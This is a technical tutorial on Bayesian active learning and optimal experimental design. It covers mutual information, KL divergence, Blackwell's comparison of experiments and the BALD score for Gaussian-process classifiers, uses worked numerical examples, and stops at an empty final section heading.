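# Choosing queries that best distinguish candidate models: mutual information, expected disagreement and Bayesian active learning

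## Candidate models, queries and answers

An investigator has several candidate models of a data source, assumes that one of them is true (or at least the best), and can query the source, though each query uses resources. The aim is to identify that model with few queries. Statisticians study this problem as part of optimal experimental design. In machine learning it belongs to active learning, the study of programs that choose their own training data, although most researchers there care more about accurate predictions than about identifying the true model.

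Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, describe a typical case in which a drug slows down an enzyme. In one model, the drug competes with the molecule that the enzyme acts on; in the other, it attaches elsewhere on the enzyme. Both models may fit the first measurements equally well. An experiment that adds a large amount of the molecule can tell them apart, because the added molecules would crowd out a competing drug and the enzyme would speed up again, whereas a drug attached elsewhere would keep slowing it.

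In this example, the two accounts of the drug are the *candidate models*, the experimental conditions are the *query*, and the measured rate is the *response*. A query can also be a document for someone to label or a question for a participant in a psychology experiment.

### What an answer costs

Choosing queries carefully is worthwhile only when answers are hard to obtain, and they often are. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) notes that marking the phonemes in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording, and that marking gene and disease names in biomedical text often requires a biologist with a doctorate. *RAIDAL* (2026), a paper on automatic sign language recognition, reports that annotation took roughly 40 minutes per minute of video for one dataset and 80 for another. Computing an answer can also be slow. *Can AI be Easy?* (2026) reports that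 an exhaustive test of the settings of a video encoder with 11 parameters ran for more than 1,000 hours. In behavioural experiments, the participant's attention may be the scarce resource, as Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024) point out at the start of *Knowing what to know*.

For some tasks, labels now cost almost nothing. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8 US cents and a label from the language model GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. According to *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a self-hosted language model costs no more than a quarter of a cent per example, but expert annotation is likely to stay hard to scale because few experts are available. Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Selection to Generation* that language models also carry biases from their training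 data into the labels. To learn how a particular enzyme behaves or what a particular participant would choose, the investigator still has to pay to test that enzyme or ask that participant, so the number of queries stays small.

### Pool queries and invented queries

The investigator can choose queries from a *fixed pool* of unlabeled inputs, such as a folder of documents, and send them to an annotator. With *invented queries* ("membership query synthesis"), the investigator can make up any input. Settles also describes a halfway case, in which inputs arrive one by one and the learner decides whether to request each one's label or skip it.

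Inventing queries instead of choosing them from a pool can greatly reduce the number needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) starts with a case where a pool works just as well. A rule labels each number between 0 and 1 "yes" if it lies above a hidden threshold. Locating the threshold to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels if the numbers are chosen at random, but on the order of log(1/ε) with binary search. For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand labels against ten. A large pool is enough here because it contains all the points needed for the search.

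In two dimensions, choosing queries from a pool can take many more queries than inventing them. Let the hidden rule be a straight line with "yes" on one side of it, and let the n points of the pool lie on a circle. For each point, there is a line with only that point on its "yes" side. If the hidden rule is one of these n lines, a "no" for one point rules out only one line, and the investigator may have to query nearly the whole pool. A point invented just outside the circle lies on the "yes" side of many of the lines, so a single answer can rule out a large share of them, and something like binary search works again. Wang and Dughmi state that the number of queries grows like 1/ε with a pool and like log(1/ε) with invented queries. Inventing queries brings no such speed-up if the answer is "yes" only inside some unknown interval, since a very short interval could be anywhere.

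Invented queries nevertheless have a poor reputation in practice, much of it due to a 1992 experiment on handwritten digits by Lang and Baum. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the program asked people about random-looking blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. Invented queries can also be informative but irrelevant. *Information, prediction, and query by committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues) describes a guessing game with two hidden numbers, in which a learner can keep halving the range of one number forever, learning as much each time as a yes/no answer can hold, and never find out anything about the other.

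Generated queries that people can't read are not a problem when a laboratory experiment supplies the answers. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that devised experiments on yeast mutants to work out what certain genes do, ran them with a laboratory robot, and discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted. Its method of choosing experiments cost a third as much as always running the cheapest one, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Language models have led researchers to reconsider generating queries for text, and Xia and colleagues describe a move from selecting queries from a fixed pool towards writing new ones on demand.

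### The prior and Bayes' rule

Here m is a candidate model, x is a query and y is its response. Each candidate assigns a probability, p(y | x, m), to every possible response to every query. One of the candidates generates the real responses, but the investigator does not know which. Sloman and colleagues use the same setup. The investigator's starting beliefs form the *prior*, which assigns each candidate a probability p(m), and these probabilities add up to 1. The prior may reflect earlier evidence or the lack of any. Yuh and colleagues give every candidate the same prior probability.

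A model is often an equation with unknown numbers, such as the enzyme's maximum reaction rate. The probability it assigns to a response is then an average over the plausible values of those numbers. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) makes the simpler assumption that the rival models contain no unknown numbers, so one equation with two different sets of numbers can count as two rivals.

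Before the response arrives, the investigator's own forecast is the *averaged prediction*, in which each candidate's forecast counts in proportion to its probability:

p(y | x) = Σ p(m) × p(y | x, m), summed over the candidates m.

Once the response is in, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each candidate, the *posterior*:

p(m | x, y) = p(m) × p(y | x, m) / p(y | x).

A candidate's probability therefore rises if the candidate gave the observed response a higher probability than the averaged prediction did, and falls if it gave a lower one.

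A bag holds five coins. Two are fair, two land heads with probability 0.6, and one lands heads with probability 0.9. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The prior probabilities of the three types are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the averaged prediction for heads is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.62. The posterior probability is 0.20/0.62, or 0.32, for the fair type, 0.24/0.62, or 0.39, for the 0.6 type, and 0.18/0.62, or 0.29, for the 0.9 type. The toss shifts the probabilities a little but does not identify the coin's type.

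To compare just two candidates, it is easier to work with odds. Dividing Bayes' rule for one candidate by Bayes' rule for another makes the averaged prediction cancel:

p(m₁ | x, y) / p(m₂ | x, y) = [p(m₁) / p(m₂)] × [p(y | x, m₁) / p(y | x, m₂)].

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, the last bracket. In the coin example, the prior odds of the 0.9 type against the fair type are 1 to 2. Heads has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the posterior odds are 0.9 to 1. If the responses are independent once the model is fixed, the ratios from successive queries multiply, and their logarithms add. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

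Some candidates, such as the threshold rules above, give every input a definite label, so they assign each possible response a probability of 0 or 1. With such candidates, Bayes' rule eliminates those that the response contradicts and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Whether or not the candidates are deterministic, updating cannot add a model that wasn't on the original list.

### Entropy and KL divergence

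To say how far the investigator still is from knowing the answer, one needs a measure of the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. The usual one is *entropy*:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p), summed over the possibilities.

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. If three candidates M1, M2 and M3 have prior probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is the average number of yes/no questions an investigator would need to identify the model if an oracle could answer questions about the model itself. The first question, "Is it M1?", would identify the model half the time, and "Is it M2?" would settle the remaining cases. Three equally likely candidates would have a slightly higher entropy, 1.58 bits, and an investigator who is certain has an entropy of zero. In practice there is no such oracle, and the investigator can only question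 the source of the data, whose responses give indirect and often noisy evidence about the model.

Entropy describes one distribution. *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far a distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log₂[P(y) / Q(y)], summed over the responses y.

For responses on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information*. If P is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 and Q is a fair coin, then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232, or about 0.53 bits. D(Q‖P) is about 0.74 bits, so the order of the distributions matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

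According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced the measure for the statistical problem of discrimination. The odds form of Bayes' rule explains why it suits that problem. The quantity inside the sum is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the sum averages it over the responses that P would produce. So if the true coin is the 0.9 coin, each toss adds 0.53 bits on average to the logarithm of its odds against the fair coin. Starting from even odds, 13 tosses add about 6.9 bits, which gives odds of roughly 120 to 1. The divergence of the 0.6 coin from the fair coin is only 0.029 bits, so the same weight of evidence would take about 240 tosses. An investigator who isn't limited to tossing the coin can look for a query on which the candidates' predictions differ more.

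KL divergence can also compare the investigator's beliefs before and after a response. Sloman and colleagues use the divergence of the posterior from the prior to measure how much the investigator learns from a response.

### Four queries to choose from

Return to M1, M2 and M3, with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The investigator can afford one query for now and has four to choose from. Each gets the response "yes" or "no", and the candidates give "yes" these probabilities:

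| Query | M1 (prior 0.5) | M2 (prior 0.25) | M3 (prior 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Readers may find it useful to guess which query is best before using a formula to rank them. The averaged prediction is little help because it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for A, B and D, and 0.7 for C.

Query A can be ruled out because all three models give "yes" the same probability. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior equals the prior whichever answer comes back. The answer is as hard to predict as a fair coin toss, but it doesn't depend on which model is true. Query D separates M1 from M2 and M3, as B does, but much more weakly. A "yes" to D multiplies the odds on M1 against either rival by about 1.2, while a "yes" to B multiplies them by 9. That leaves B and C. Each can shift odds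 by a factor of 9, but B can't separate M2 from M3, and C can't separate M1 from M2. They also differ in which model they test, since B tests M1, which has the highest prior probability, while C tests M3, whose prior probability is only 0.25.

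## Mutual information as the value of a query

One way to choose between B and C is to compare how much entropy over the candidates each would remove. The investigator can't know this in advance, because it depends on the answer, but can work out the posterior for each possible answer and take the average. The result is the *mutual information* between the model and the response, also called the *expected information gain*:

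I(x) = H(m) − Σ p(y | x) × H(m | x, y), summed over the responses y.

Here H(m) is the entropy of the prior, and H(m | x, y) is the entropy of the posterior after the response y. The weights p(y | x) come from the averaged prediction.

For query B, the prior entropy is 1.5 bits and both answers have a probability of 0.5. A "yes" changes the probabilities of M1, M2 and M3 to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 0.569 bits. A "no" changes them to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, with an entropy of 1.369 bits. The average is 0.969 bits, so B is worth 1.5 − 0.969 = 0.531 bits. The same calculation for all four queries gives:

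| Query | Probability of "yes" | Entropy after "yes" | Entropy after "no" | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.569 | 1.369 | 0.969 | 0.531 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.108 | 1.041 | 1.088 | 0.412 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.443 | 1.543 | 1.493 | 0.007 |

B scores highest, but it leads C only because of the prior. If M1 and M3 swapped prior probabilities, B and C would swap scores. D scores poorly because mutual information grows roughly with the square of the differences between predictions when those differences are small. D's "yes" probabilities differ by 0.1, an eighth of the difference for B, but its mutual information is less than a seventieth of B's.

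Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced this way of valuing experiments, deriving it from Claude Shannon's work on information. He was thinking of experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, call it "Lindley's measure". Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, describes it as the default criterion in Bayesian experimental design.

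David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* applied the idea to choosing training data for a learning program. MacKay warns that such criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, "which may prove to be their main weakness". Paninski describes a "somewhat scattered" literature on similar ideas in statistics, computer vision and machine learning. Engineers use the same objective to choose from a fixed list of sensor positions, loads or test protocols. Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) address this kind of problem in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*.

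### Two equivalent definitions

Some authors define mutual information through KL divergence instead of entropy. The two definitions agree because the posteriors, averaged over the possible responses, give back the prior:

Σ p(y | x) × p(m | x, y) = p(m), summed over the responses y.

With query B, for example, the probability of M1 goes to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances, and the average is the 0.5 it started from. One can therefore write the prior entropy as an average over responses too, replacing the weight p(m) in front of each logarithm by this sum. Subtracting the expected posterior entropy then combines the logarithms:

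I(x) = Σ p(y | x) × [Σ p(m | x, y) × log₂(p(m | x, y) / p(m))].

The outer sum runs over responses and the inner sum over candidates. The inner sum is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, so mutual information is also the expected size of the change in the investigator's beliefs.

The two definitions agree on average but not for each answer. A "yes" to B lowers the entropy by 0.931 bits and a "no" by only 0.131, but the KL divergence is 0.531 bits in both cases. A "no" changes the probability of M1 as much as a "yes" does, but it leaves most of the probability split evenly between M2 and M3, so much of the uncertainty remains. Authors can therefore differ on how much information a single response provides. Dinkel and colleagues use the fall in entropy, and Sloman and colleagues use the KL divergence. Both choices rank queries in the same order.

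The other definition compares two distributions over pairs of a model and a response. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) × p(m | x, y) is the joint probability p(m, y | x), and the ratio of posterior to prior equals p(m, y | x) / [p(m) × p(y | x)]. Substituting both gives

I(x) = Σ p(m, y | x) × log₂(p(m, y | x) / [p(m) × p(y | x)]), summed over all pairs.

This is the KL divergence of the joint distribution from the product of its marginals, which the joint distribution would equal if the response were independent of the model. For B, M1 and "yes" occur together with probability 0.45, whereas under independence the probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula is symmetric in model and response, so one can also write it with entropies of the response instead of entropies of the model. That form needs no posteriors, and Foster connects it with active learning in *BALD and BED*.

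### Limits and additivity

Mutual information is never negative, because it is the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. It is zero only if every candidate with a non-zero prior probability predicts the same distribution of responses, as with query A. So a query never increases the investigator's expected uncertainty, although it may not be worth the resources it takes.

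A query can't be worth more than the prior entropy, since the entropy that remains after a response can't fall below zero. It reaches this limit only if every possible response identifies the model with certainty.

When there is a finite list of possible responses, the mutual information also can't exceed the entropy of the response. Because the joint formula is symmetric, mutual information equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the response from learning the true model, and that fall can't exceed the initial uncertainty. A yes/no query is therefore worth at most 1 bit, and a query with four possible responses at most 2 bits.

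Information also adds up over successive queries, a property called the *chain rule*. Write H₀ for the prior entropy, and H₁ and H₂ for the expected entropies after one and two responses. The total expected gain is

H₀ − H₂ = (H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂).

The first bracket is the mutual information of the first query. The second is the mutual information of the second query, calculated from the posterior after the first response and averaged over the possible first responses. Since 1,000 equally likely candidates have an entropy of 9.97 bits and each yes/no answer provides at most 1 bit, this means that no strategy is guaranteed to find the true model in fewer than ten yes/no queries.

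Under the chain rule, the investigator can't add up scores that were all computed from the same prior. Suppose the investigator asks B twice and the two responses are independent once the model is fixed. The first response is worth 0.531 bits, but the second adds only 0.211 because the first has already revealed some of the same information. The pair is therefore worth 0.742 bits rather than 1.062. In the extreme case, as Ginebra points out, repeating an experiment that identifies the model with certainty adds nothing. He also observes that almost no measure of information would satisfy a requirement that the values of independent experiments add up.

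### Answers that increase uncertainty

The guarantee that uncertainty won't rise holds only on average. In the table, a "no" to D raises the entropy from 1.5 to 1.543 bits. A surprising answer can raise it more when the investigator is fairly confident. Suppose two candidates have prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. The probability of a "yes" to a query is 0.1 under the first candidate and 0.9 under the second. The joint probability of a "yes" and each candidate is the same, 0.9 × 0.1 for the first and 0.1 × 0.9 for the second, so a "yes" makes the candidates equally probable and raises the entropy to 1 bit.

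The query is still worth asking. A "yes" would increase the investigator's uncertainty, but its probability is only 0.18, and a "no" would reduce the entropy to 0.095 bits, so the expected gain is 0.211 bits. The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.737 bits after a "yes" and 0.096 bits after a "no", so by that measure the investigator learns far more from a "yes". If the investigator's confidence was misplaced, the added uncertainty is the first step towards correcting it.

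However, a confident investigator may never ask the question. With prior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same query scores only 0.025 bits, even if the second candidate is the true one, because the calculation uses the investigator's own forecast of the answer. *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint, 2014) shows that always choosing the query with the lowest expected entropy can leave a learner temporarily stuck with wrong beliefs.

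### Why measure uncertainty with logarithms?

Entropy is one of many measures of uncertainty. Another is the *quadratic* measure 1 − Σp², the probability that two independent draws from a distribution differ. Its expected reduction is also never negative, and adds up over successive queries because the two-bracket argument above works for any measure of uncertainty. Choosing entropy over other measures therefore requires further premises.

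*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) starts from *scoring rules* before turning to designs that guard against a wrong model. Under a scoring rule, the investigator reports a probability for each candidate model and later receives a score that depends on the report and on which model is true. The first premise is that the rule should be *proper*, which means that reporting one's real beliefs gives the best expected score. A rule whose score equals the probability given to the true model is not proper, because someone with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 would expect 0.52 from an honest report but 0.6 from claiming to be certain of the first candidate.

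The second premise is that a query's value is the expected improvement in the investigator's score from reporting after seeing the response instead of before. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report after the response is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. If the score is the logarithm of the probability reported for the true model, the improvement is log₂[p(m | x, y) / p(m)], and its expected value is the mutual information between the model and the response.

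These two premises don't single out the logarithm, because a proper scoring rule also leads to the quadratic measure. The usual extra premise is that the score should be *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability reported for the true model. With three or more candidates, a smooth scoring rule that is proper and local must be logarithmic. To see why, let f(r) be the score for giving the true model a probability of r, and let p be the probability the reporter actually believes. At the best report, moving a little probability from one candidate to another must not raise the expected score, so p × f′(r) must be the same for every candidate. Because the rule is proper, the best report is honest, so r = p, and p × f′(p) must be the same for every candidate whatever the beliefs are. It must therefore be a constant k, so f′(p) = k/p and f is k times the natural logarithm of p, plus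 a constant. With only two candidates, one probability determines the other, so other rules are also proper and local.

Locality is the premise most open to doubt. Suppose M3 is true and two investigators gave it the same probability. One put most of the remaining probability on M2, which makes almost the same predictions as M3, and the other put it on M1, which makes very different ones. A local rule gives both investigators the same score. That is reasonable if the aim is to identify the true model, but less so if the aim is to have a model that predicts well.

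Another argument for entropy relies on a stronger kind of additivity, in which splitting a question into parts leaves the total expected uncertainty unchanged. Finding the true model among M1, M2 and M3 is the same as finding out whether it is M1 and, if it isn't, choosing between M2 and M3. Each part has an entropy of 1 bit, but the second arises only half the time, so the total is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits, which equals the entropy of the whole. The quadratic measure gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the two parts but 0.625 for the whole. The only continuous measures that always have this property and don't depend on how the candidates are labelled are multiples of entropy. This consistency is convenient, but someone with a different use for the answer may see no reason to require it.

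### Blackwell's theorem and the lack of a universal ranking

For some pairs of queries, the choice of measure makes no difference. An investigator who asks B can simulate an answer to D by reversing B's answer with probability 7/16. The result is "yes" with probability 0.55 if M1 is true and 0.45 otherwise, exactly as for D. So an answer to B is at least as useful as an answer to D, whatever the investigator uses it for. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses the standard term *garbling* for such a degraded version.

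Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, the statistician can use it to achieve any expected losses that the other allows. He proved that an experiment is always more informative than its garblings. For two candidates, he also proved the converse, that the less informative experiment is a garbling of the more informative one. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to any experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removed that restriction.

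The theorem also covers measures of uncertainty. In QuantEcon's version, experiment A is a garbling of experiment B exactly when B lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as A does under every concave measure, including entropy and the quadratic measure. Pruss (2025) makes the same connection for scoring rules, where one experiment is at least as good as another under every proper rule exactly when it ranks at least as high in this kind of comparison.

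Most choices are harder than choosing between B and D. Neither B nor C is a garbling of the other. C has the same "yes" probability under M1 and M2, so randomly reversing its answers cannot create the difference that B shows between those two models. B has the same "yes" probability under M2 and M3, so it cannot reproduce the difference that C shows between them. C and D have no fixed order either, even though C scores 0.412 bits and D scores 0.007. If the only decision depended on whether M1 or M2 was true, an answer to C would be useless and an answer to D would help slightly.

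Thus no single ranking of queries suits every purpose. Ginebra requires only that a measure of information be a single number, be zero for an experiment that reveals nothing, and never score a garbling of an experiment above the experiment itself. Mutual information meets these conditions, as do many other measures. One is the expected rise in the probability of the leading candidate, which suits someone who must name a single model and cares only about whether it is right. B and C both score 0.175 on this measure, and D scores zero because M1 stays in the lead whatever the answer.

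The conditions do exclude some plausible measures. One is how predictable the response would be if the true model were known, which favors queries with little response noise. Ginebra rejects this measure because it can assign different values to two experiments that provide the same evidence. It would also give the highest value to a question that every candidate model is certain to answer "yes".

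Mutual information ranks every pair of queries, including the many that Blackwell's comparison leaves unranked, but unlike Blackwell's comparison it requires the investigator to assign prior probabilities to the candidates. *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I* reports Lindley's opinion that a theory of the information in an experiment would seem to need Bayesian ideas, but then tries to construct one without giving probabilities to hypotheses.

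Practitioners still choose among several criteria. The design software that Chau, Segers and colleagues (2026) describe in *cvxoptdes* offers five, including one that minimises the average variance of the parameter estimates and another that minimises the largest variance of the predictions. It makes sense to pick a criterion that fits the purpose when the purpose is clear, but Bernardo notes that scientists typically have no clear idea of the utility of their results. He shows that maximising expected information is a case of maximising expected utility, given a suitable decision problem and a constraint on the utility function that he considers reasonable. That makes mutual information a sensible default for an investigator who wants to know which candidate is true and has no particular decision to make.

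## The disagreement form of mutual information

To value query B, the investigator had to work out one posterior for "yes", another for "no", and the entropy of each. A rearrangement gives the same number directly from the candidates' predictions. It starts from the joint form of mutual information, which compares p(m, y | x) with p(m) × p(y | x). Because p(m, y | x) = p(m) × p(y | x, m), the factor p(m) cancels inside the logarithm:

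I(x) = Σ p(m) × [Σ p(y | x, m) × log₂(p(y | x, m) / p(y | x))].

The outer sum runs over candidates and the inner sum over responses. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms then gives

I(x) = H(y | x) − Σ p(m) × H(y | x, m), summed over the candidates m.

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The second is the average entropy of the candidates' own predictions, which is the response noise the investigator should expect. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, named this form Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Once some responses are in, the posterior takes the place of p(m). For the four queries, the calculation is short:

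| Query | Averaged prediction for "yes" | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average entropy of the candidates' predictions | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The scores are necessarily the same as before. A query scores well if the investigator can't predict the response but could predict it much better after learning which model is true.

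### Disagreement as a divergence

The word "disagreement" in the name is meant literally. In the first formula above, the inner sum is the KL divergence of one candidate's prediction from the averaged prediction. The BALD score is therefore the average distance, in the KL sense, between the candidates and their own consensus:

I(x) = Σ p(m) × D(p(y | x, m) ‖ p(y | x)), summed over the candidates m.

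This quantity is the generalised *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which extends the ordinary version from two equally weighted distributions to any number of distributions with any weights. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the same identity for an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained, equally weighted models.

The divergence form also shows how much each candidate contributes to a query's score. For query C, the averaged prediction is 0.7. M1 and M2 both predict 0.9, a divergence of 0.168 bits from the average, while M3 predicts 0.1, a divergence of 1.146 bits. Weighting these by the prior probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.168 + 0.25 × 1.146 = 0.412 bits. More than two-thirds of this score comes from M3, even though it has only a quarter of the prior probability.

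Mutual information never exceeds the prior entropy, so the BALD score is finite for any finite list of candidates, even though KL divergence can be infinite.

### Why the least predictable response can be worthless

A simpler rule, which statisticians call *maximum-entropy sampling*, is to choose the query whose response is hardest to predict. It keeps the first term of the score and drops the second. In the table, the rule ties A, B and D because the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for all three. For A, the whole bit is response noise, so the investigator would be just as unsure of the answer after learning the true model. For B, less than half of the bit is noise. The rule also ranks A above C, although A gives no information about which model is true and C gives 0.412 bits.

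The problem gets worse over several queries. Suppose the investigator breaks the tie by asking B first. After either answer, the predictive entropy falls to 0.68 bits for B and 0.995 bits for D, and is below 1 bit for C. A stays at exactly 1 bit, so the rule chooses A next. The answer to A does not change the posterior, so A remains the least predictable query, and the investigator keeps asking it forever without learning anything more.

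Houlsby and colleagues describe similar behavior in classification, where the rule can repeatedly select points near the boundary between two classes or in regions with noisy labels. Committees of models that vote can have the same problem, because a vote doesn't record how confident each model is.

Maximum-entropy sampling is sound when the second term is the same for every query, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking. It correctly ranks B above C because both have 0.469 bits of noise. The condition also holds when the candidates are deterministic, and in regression when the measurement error has the same spread everywhere. According to Houlsby and colleagues, Sebastiani and Wynn proposed the rule in 2000 for regression of that kind. In classification, the noise usually varies between inputs, so the second term has to stay.

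### One posterior instead of thousands

The BALD form saves little work with three candidates and two answers. It saves more with models that have many unknown parameters, where each setting of the parameters counts as a candidate. Houlsby and colleagues list two difficulties with the original formula. First, it requires the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters, which is usually intractable, and estimates of it from random samples tend to be biased. Earlier methods, including MacKay's, avoided this by using the entropy of a simpler approximate posterior. Second, the formula requires a new posterior for every combination of query and response. An investigator with 1,000 possible queries and ten possible responses to each would have to compute 10,000 posteriors to choose one query.

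The BALD form uses only the current posterior, however many queries there are. Its entropies are also over the possible responses, which are normally few. If the responses are "yes" and "no", each entropy depends on a single probability. The investigator still has to average over the posterior, but averaging predictions is much easier than measuring the posterior's entropy.

### The Gaussian-process classifier

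Houlsby and colleagues applied the score to a model for which the original formula isn't well defined. In a *Gaussian-process classifier*, each candidate is a function f that assigns a real number to every input. The probability of "yes" at x is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so f(x) = 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and f(x) = 2 gives 0.98. The prior is a *Gaussian process*, under which the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function, or *kernel*, specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related. Since f has infinitely many values, its posterior has no usable entropy, but the response to a query is either "yes" or "no", so its entropy is well defined.

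The method has four steps:

1. Approximate the posterior. After some labels, the exact posterior over f is no longer Gaussian, so the investigator fits a Gaussian one with a standard method. At each input x, f(x) then has a mean μ and a variance σ².
2. Compute the averaged prediction, which is Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1)), and take its entropy. With h(p) for the entropy of a yes/no response with probability p, the first term is h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))).
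3. Average the entropy h(Φ(f)) over the Gaussian distribution of f(x). This integral has no exact formula, but the curve exp(−f² / (π ln 2)) stays within 0.003 bits of h(Φ(f)), and its average does have one.
4. Subtract the second term from the first and choose the input with the highest score.

The result is a closed formula:

I(x) ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − C × exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²))) / √(σ² + C²), where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04.

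Two inputs with μ = 0, one with σ = 0.1 and the other with σ = 2, both have an averaged prediction of 0.5, so maximum-entropy sampling ranks them equally. The BALD score is 0.005 bits for the first and 0.54 bits for the second. Nearly all plausible functions give each label a probability close to 0.5 at the first input, while at the second many of them predict a label with some confidence but differ on which one.

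Houlsby and colleagues measured the effect of these approximations on a cancer dataset. They used extensive simulation to find the most informative query, then calculated how much less information the approximate method's choice would provide. The curve in step 3 reduced the information by only 0.16%. The Gaussian posterior in step 1 caused a much larger loss, which depended on how they fitted it. The loss was about 7.5% with *expectation propagation*, which adjusts the Gaussian repeatedly to account for each label, and 41.6% with the *Laplace approximation*, which fits a Gaussian around the peak of the posterior. They used expectation propagation in their experiments. Even an exact formula for the score can therefore lead to poor queries if the posterior is badly approximated.

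The same classifier can learn preferences. Here a query is a pair of items, u and v, and the response is the item that someone prefers. Each item has a hidden value f, and the person compares the two values with some Gaussian noise, so the probability of preferring u depends only on the difference g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v). If f has a Gaussian-process prior, so does g, with the kernel

k(u₁, u₂) + k(v₁, v₂) − k(u₁, v₂) − k(v₁, u₂)

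for two pairs (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂). Choosing which pair to show someone is therefore the classification problem again with a different kernel, and the closed formula still applies. The kernel also ensures that the probabilities of preferring u to v and v to u add up to 1.

### How well the score performed

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on choosing queries from fixed pools. They designed three artificial datasets to be difficult for active learning methods. One had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, another had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, and the third was a checkerboard with several separate regions of each class. They also used eight standard classification datasets and three preference tasks that they made from regression data. They compared BALD with several methods, including random choice, maximum-entropy sampling, voting committees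 of 2 and 100 models, a method based on support vector machines, and two methods that try to minimise the expected loss from future errors.

On the noisy block, maximum-entropy sampling and the committees did badly, as expected from queries A and B. On the checkerboard, which has no label noise, maximum-entropy sampling was equivalent to BALD. It also matched BALD on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that those datasets contain little noise.

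For an overall comparison, the experimenters counted how many more labels each method needed than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance of a classifier trained on the whole pool. Every other method needed more on average. One of the cost-minimising methods came closest, with a median of 1.4 extra labels and an interquartile range that included zero, but it took much more computing time and had access to the test inputs, which BALD did not. BALD sometimes did poorly on its first few queries, possibly because the experimenters fixed the kernel's settings in advance. They suggest choosing the first few points at random.

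These results support the second term of the score, but mostly where noise varies a lot between inputs. They measure classification accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of how fast the method identifies a true model. Later users have also mostly wanted accuracy. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, used BALD with neural networks to choose which galaxy images volunteers should classify, and report needing up to 35–60% fewer labelled galaxies, depending on the feature.

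### Does the score measure ignorance?

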